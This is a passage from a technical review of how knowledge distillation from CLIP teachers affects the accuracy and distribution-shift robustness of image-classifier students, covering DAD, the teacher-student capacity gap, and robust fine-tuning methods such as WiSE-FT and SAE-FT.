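| With DAD images, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 63.6 | 53.7 | 46.0 | 29.1 | 4.5 |

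When trained on only the original images, the weaker teacher's student scores 4.2 points higher on ImageNet-R than the stronger teacher's student but 2.1 points lower on ImageNet, so its ImageNet-R lead is effective robustness. Zhou and colleagues describe their results with and without adversarial images as similar and do not discuss this reversal.

One explanation is that a teacher's robustness matters little if few images in the transfer set require it. On ordinary photographs, the student may benefit more from a teacher it can copy easily, and a convolutional teacher may be easier for a convolutional student to copy. Altered images would then let the student learn more from the stronger teacher. But in DAD the teacher also supplies the gradients used to alter the images and then filters the results, so the two students trained on different images. ViT-L/14 may have done better because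 it produced better images, better targets, or both. Training a student on one teacher's images with the other teacher's probabilities would separate these effects.

With the ViT-L/14 teacher, adding adversarial images to the transfer set lowered ImageNet accuracy by 10.9 points for ResNet-34 but by only 2.1 for ResNet-50. ResNet-34 may be too small to match the teacher on both the original and the adversarial images. The runs with adversarial images may also have used the same weak training recipe as the undistilled ResNet-34, whose accuracy is well below that of PyTorch's version. Comparing the two teachers on the same kind of transfer set is therefore more reliable than comparing the two kinds of transfer set.

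With adversarial images, ViT-L/14 was the better teacher on ImageNet-R for all four students. Its lead was about four points for the two convolutional networks, 14 for ViT-S and 16 for ViT-B. This somewhat supports the idea that it helps for the teacher and student to have similar architectures.

Size seems to explain better than architecture why ResNet-50 gained less than ViT-B from DAD. ViT-S is a transformer like ViT-B, but it is about the size of ResNet-50. With the ViT-L/14 teacher, its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 36.9% to 52.9%, closing 31% of the gap. That is almost the same as ResNet-50's 30% and far below ViT-B's 53%.

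The teacher's training data also matters. Zhou and colleagues distilled three robust teachers, all trained only on ImageNet, into ResNet-34 students without using adversarial images. These students scored between 37.8% and 38.2% on ImageNet-R, lower than the students of either CLIP model, although their ImageNet accuracy was similar.

### The capacity gap

Earlier work had already suggested that a teacher can be too strong for its student. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with three teachers. As the teacher's accuracy rose from 69.76% to 76.15%, the student's fell from 69.43% to 69.05%. Without a teacher, the student scored 69.76%. They concluded that a small network can't represent the function a large one has learned, a problem now called the capacity gap.

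Some such trade-off is easy to derive. Whenever a student misclassifies an image, either the teacher is wrong too or the two disagree, so

student's error ≤ teacher's error + share of images on which they disagree

A stronger teacher makes fewer errors, but the student may disagree with it more often. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one student disagreed with its teacher on 4.05% of test images when the teacher was three times as wide as the student, and on 4.81% when it was eight times as wide. The bound on the student's error rate is the sum of the teacher's error rate and the disagreement rate, so it improves only if the wider teacher's error rate is more than 0.76 percentage points lower.

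These figures are weaker evidence of limited capacity than they appear. The same student disagreed with its teachers on at most 0.31% of the training images. Its disagreement is mainly on new images, so it seems to come more from a lack of data. A smaller student disagreed with its teachers on 1.7% to 1.9% of training images, but no more with the widest teacher than with the narrowest. On ImageNet, Cho and Hariharan rely on the distillation loss, which can't be compared directly between teachers because their formula includes the teacher's uncertainty.

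The remedies had mixed results. Distilling first into a medium-sized network and then into the small one did not help. Stopping distillation partway and finishing on labels alone raised ResNet-18 above its undistilled accuracy with every teacher, though the largest teacher was still the worst of the three, by about a third of a point. Stopping the teacher's own training early also made it a better teacher.

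Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, attribute the mismatch to the targets the student learns from. They found that larger teachers distinguish less sharply between the wrong classes, although teachers of all sizes broadly agree on which classes are similar. Sharpening those distinctions reduced the problem, which suggests that the gap in size was not the only obstacle. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which a student matches its teacher more closely without improving at the task.

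### Stronger CLIP teachers and visual question answering

Tuchinda, Pengpun and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students*, looked for the same effect in CLIP-style models. They distilled five teachers into small image encoders on the CC12M web images, using the *CLIP-KD* losses. They then connected each encoder to a small language model and tested how well the pair answered questions about pictures, a task called visual question answering (VQA). The student in this table is a ViT-T with 5.5 million parameters. SigLIP is another image-text model.

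| Teacher | Parameters, millions | Teacher's VQA score | Student's VQA score | Gap | Student on ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 428 | 38.79 | 30.41 | 8.38 | 25.30 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 304 | 36.94 | 30.29 | 6.65 | 34.55 |
| DFN ViT-L | 304 | 35.48 | 31.34 | 4.14 | 37.55 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 86 | 34.65 | 30.95 | 3.70 | 36.56 |
| DFN ViT-B | 86 | 33.77 | 30.45 | 3.32 | 39.65 |

The gap between teacher and student grows with the teacher's score mainly because the student's score hardly changes. On VQA, the teachers' scores span five points and the students' scores span one. On ImageNet, the larger teachers lowered the student's score by about two points in both the CLIP and DFN families.

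Tuchinda and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in capacity. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar the student's internal representations were to the teacher's. CKA is 1 when two sets of representations are identical apart from rotation and scale. On ImageNet images, CKA was 0.785 with CLIP ViT-B as the teacher and 0.684 with CLIP ViT-L.

The paper's further experiments suggest that capacity was not the main limit, at least on ImageNet. Training the ViT-T for 96 passes through the data instead of 32 raised its accuracy above 40% with either ViT-L teacher. VQA scores, however, stayed between 30 and 32 regardless of training length. The ranking of teachers also depended on the loss. With a KL loss alone, the student scored 32.1% with the larger DFN teacher and 27.3% with the smaller one.

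Neither these tests nor Cho and Hariharan's involve a distribution shift, so they show only that a small student can fail to benefit from a strong teacher. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of teacher can affect clean accuracy and robustness differently. Of all the teachers they tried with DAD, CLIP ViT-L/14 gave ResNet-34 the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the highest on renditions.

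### Keeping robustness that the student already has

A ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet has to acquire robustness from its teacher, but Kang and colleagues' student started with CLIP's weights, so it only had to keep the robustness it already had. A linear student that started with its teacher's weights would keep those weights, but in a real network, training on photographs can still disrupt how it processes drawings.

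Kang and colleagues' other experiments show how much the result depends on the starting weights. With the ViT-L/14 teacher and 1% of the labels, they froze the student's image encoder and trained only the output layers. The student scored 76.1% on ImageNet-R and 49.8% on ImageNet-A, both higher than before training. Training the whole network with the same teacher and share of labels raised the ImageNet score by 4.1 points but lowered ImageNet-R by 5.2 and ImageNet-A by 8.7. Little of the frozen student's robustness came from the teacher, since training on labels alone gave 74.6% on ImageNet-R and 48.6% on ImageNet-A.

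An early way to train the whole network and keep its robustness was WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in work published in 2022. It fine-tunes CLIP as usual and then averages the old and new weights:

θ = (1 − α) θ_zero-shot + α θ_fine-tuned

*Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) still cites it as a good compromise between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy under shift. Morelli and colleagues compared it with newer methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. The last row repeats the results of Kang and colleagues' student for comparison.

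| Accuracy, % | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.7 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 71.7 | 49.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 78.7 | 52.2 |
| Penalty on changed embeddings | 82.8 | 73.9 | 53.1 | 78.6 | 52.4 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 73.9 | 53.4 | 78.5 | 52.6 |
| DHO, DFN ViT-H/14 teacher, 10% of labels | 82.8 | 73.6 | 50.7 | 67.7 | 37.8 |

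The fourth method adds one term to the label loss, λ‖r − r₀‖², where r is the model's current embedding of a training image and r₀ is the original CLIP's. This is feature matching with the student's own starting point as the teacher. That teacher scores 77.7% on ImageNet-R, compared with 92.3% for the DFN ViT-H/14. Yet at the same ImageNet accuracy, its student scores 10.9 points higher on ImageNet-R and 14.6 points higher on ImageNet-A than the student taught by the DFN model. The teacher isn't the only difference, because the student with the weaker teacher also had all of ImageNet's labels and a different training recipe. Still, when a student starts out robust, keeping its embeddings close to the original ones seems to help more than training it to match a stronger teacher.

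SAE-FT, Morelli and colleagues' own method, penalizes only some changes to the embeddings. It first trains a sparse autoencoder on the original CLIP's embeddings. This network represents each embedding with a few active features from a large set. During fine-tuning, SAE-FT penalizes activating features that were inactive for that image in the original model, but lets features that were already active become stronger or weaker. On average under distribution shift, it scores only 0.1 points higher than the simple penalty, which is about the variation between runs.

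How much the embeddings change only roughly explains the results. Their CKA similarity to the original embeddings was 0.40 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.83 with WiSE-FT and 1.00 with the simple penalty, but the last two methods are almost equally robust.

Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its starting point helps only if the starting point was good. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera pictures, zero-shot CLIP has an F1 score of just 11.0 at camera locations outside the training set. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 35.6 there, the simple penalty 34.7, and SAE-FT 38.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs.

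Other ways of restraining fine-tuning also work. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty meant to favour simpler functions and reports gains for CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and five distribution-shifted datasets.

These methods do not make a model smaller. Weight averaging needs two networks with the same architecture, so it cannot combine a ResNet-50 with CLIP ViT-L/14. They could help only a small student that is already somewhat robust, such as a compact CLIP-style model distilled on web images. Fine-tuning such a model with a penalty on changes to its embeddings would be a natural next experiment.

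Starting weights can also help a student that still has much to learn. Zhou and colleagues applied DAD to a ViT-B pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, and the model scored 72.1% on ImageNet-R, compared with 65.1% without that pretraining. The same pretraining raised the score of DAT, which uses no teacher, from 47.3% to 55.2%. DAD's lead over DAT was about 17 points with the pretraining and 18 without it, so broader pretraining and a CLIP teacher seem to contribute separately.
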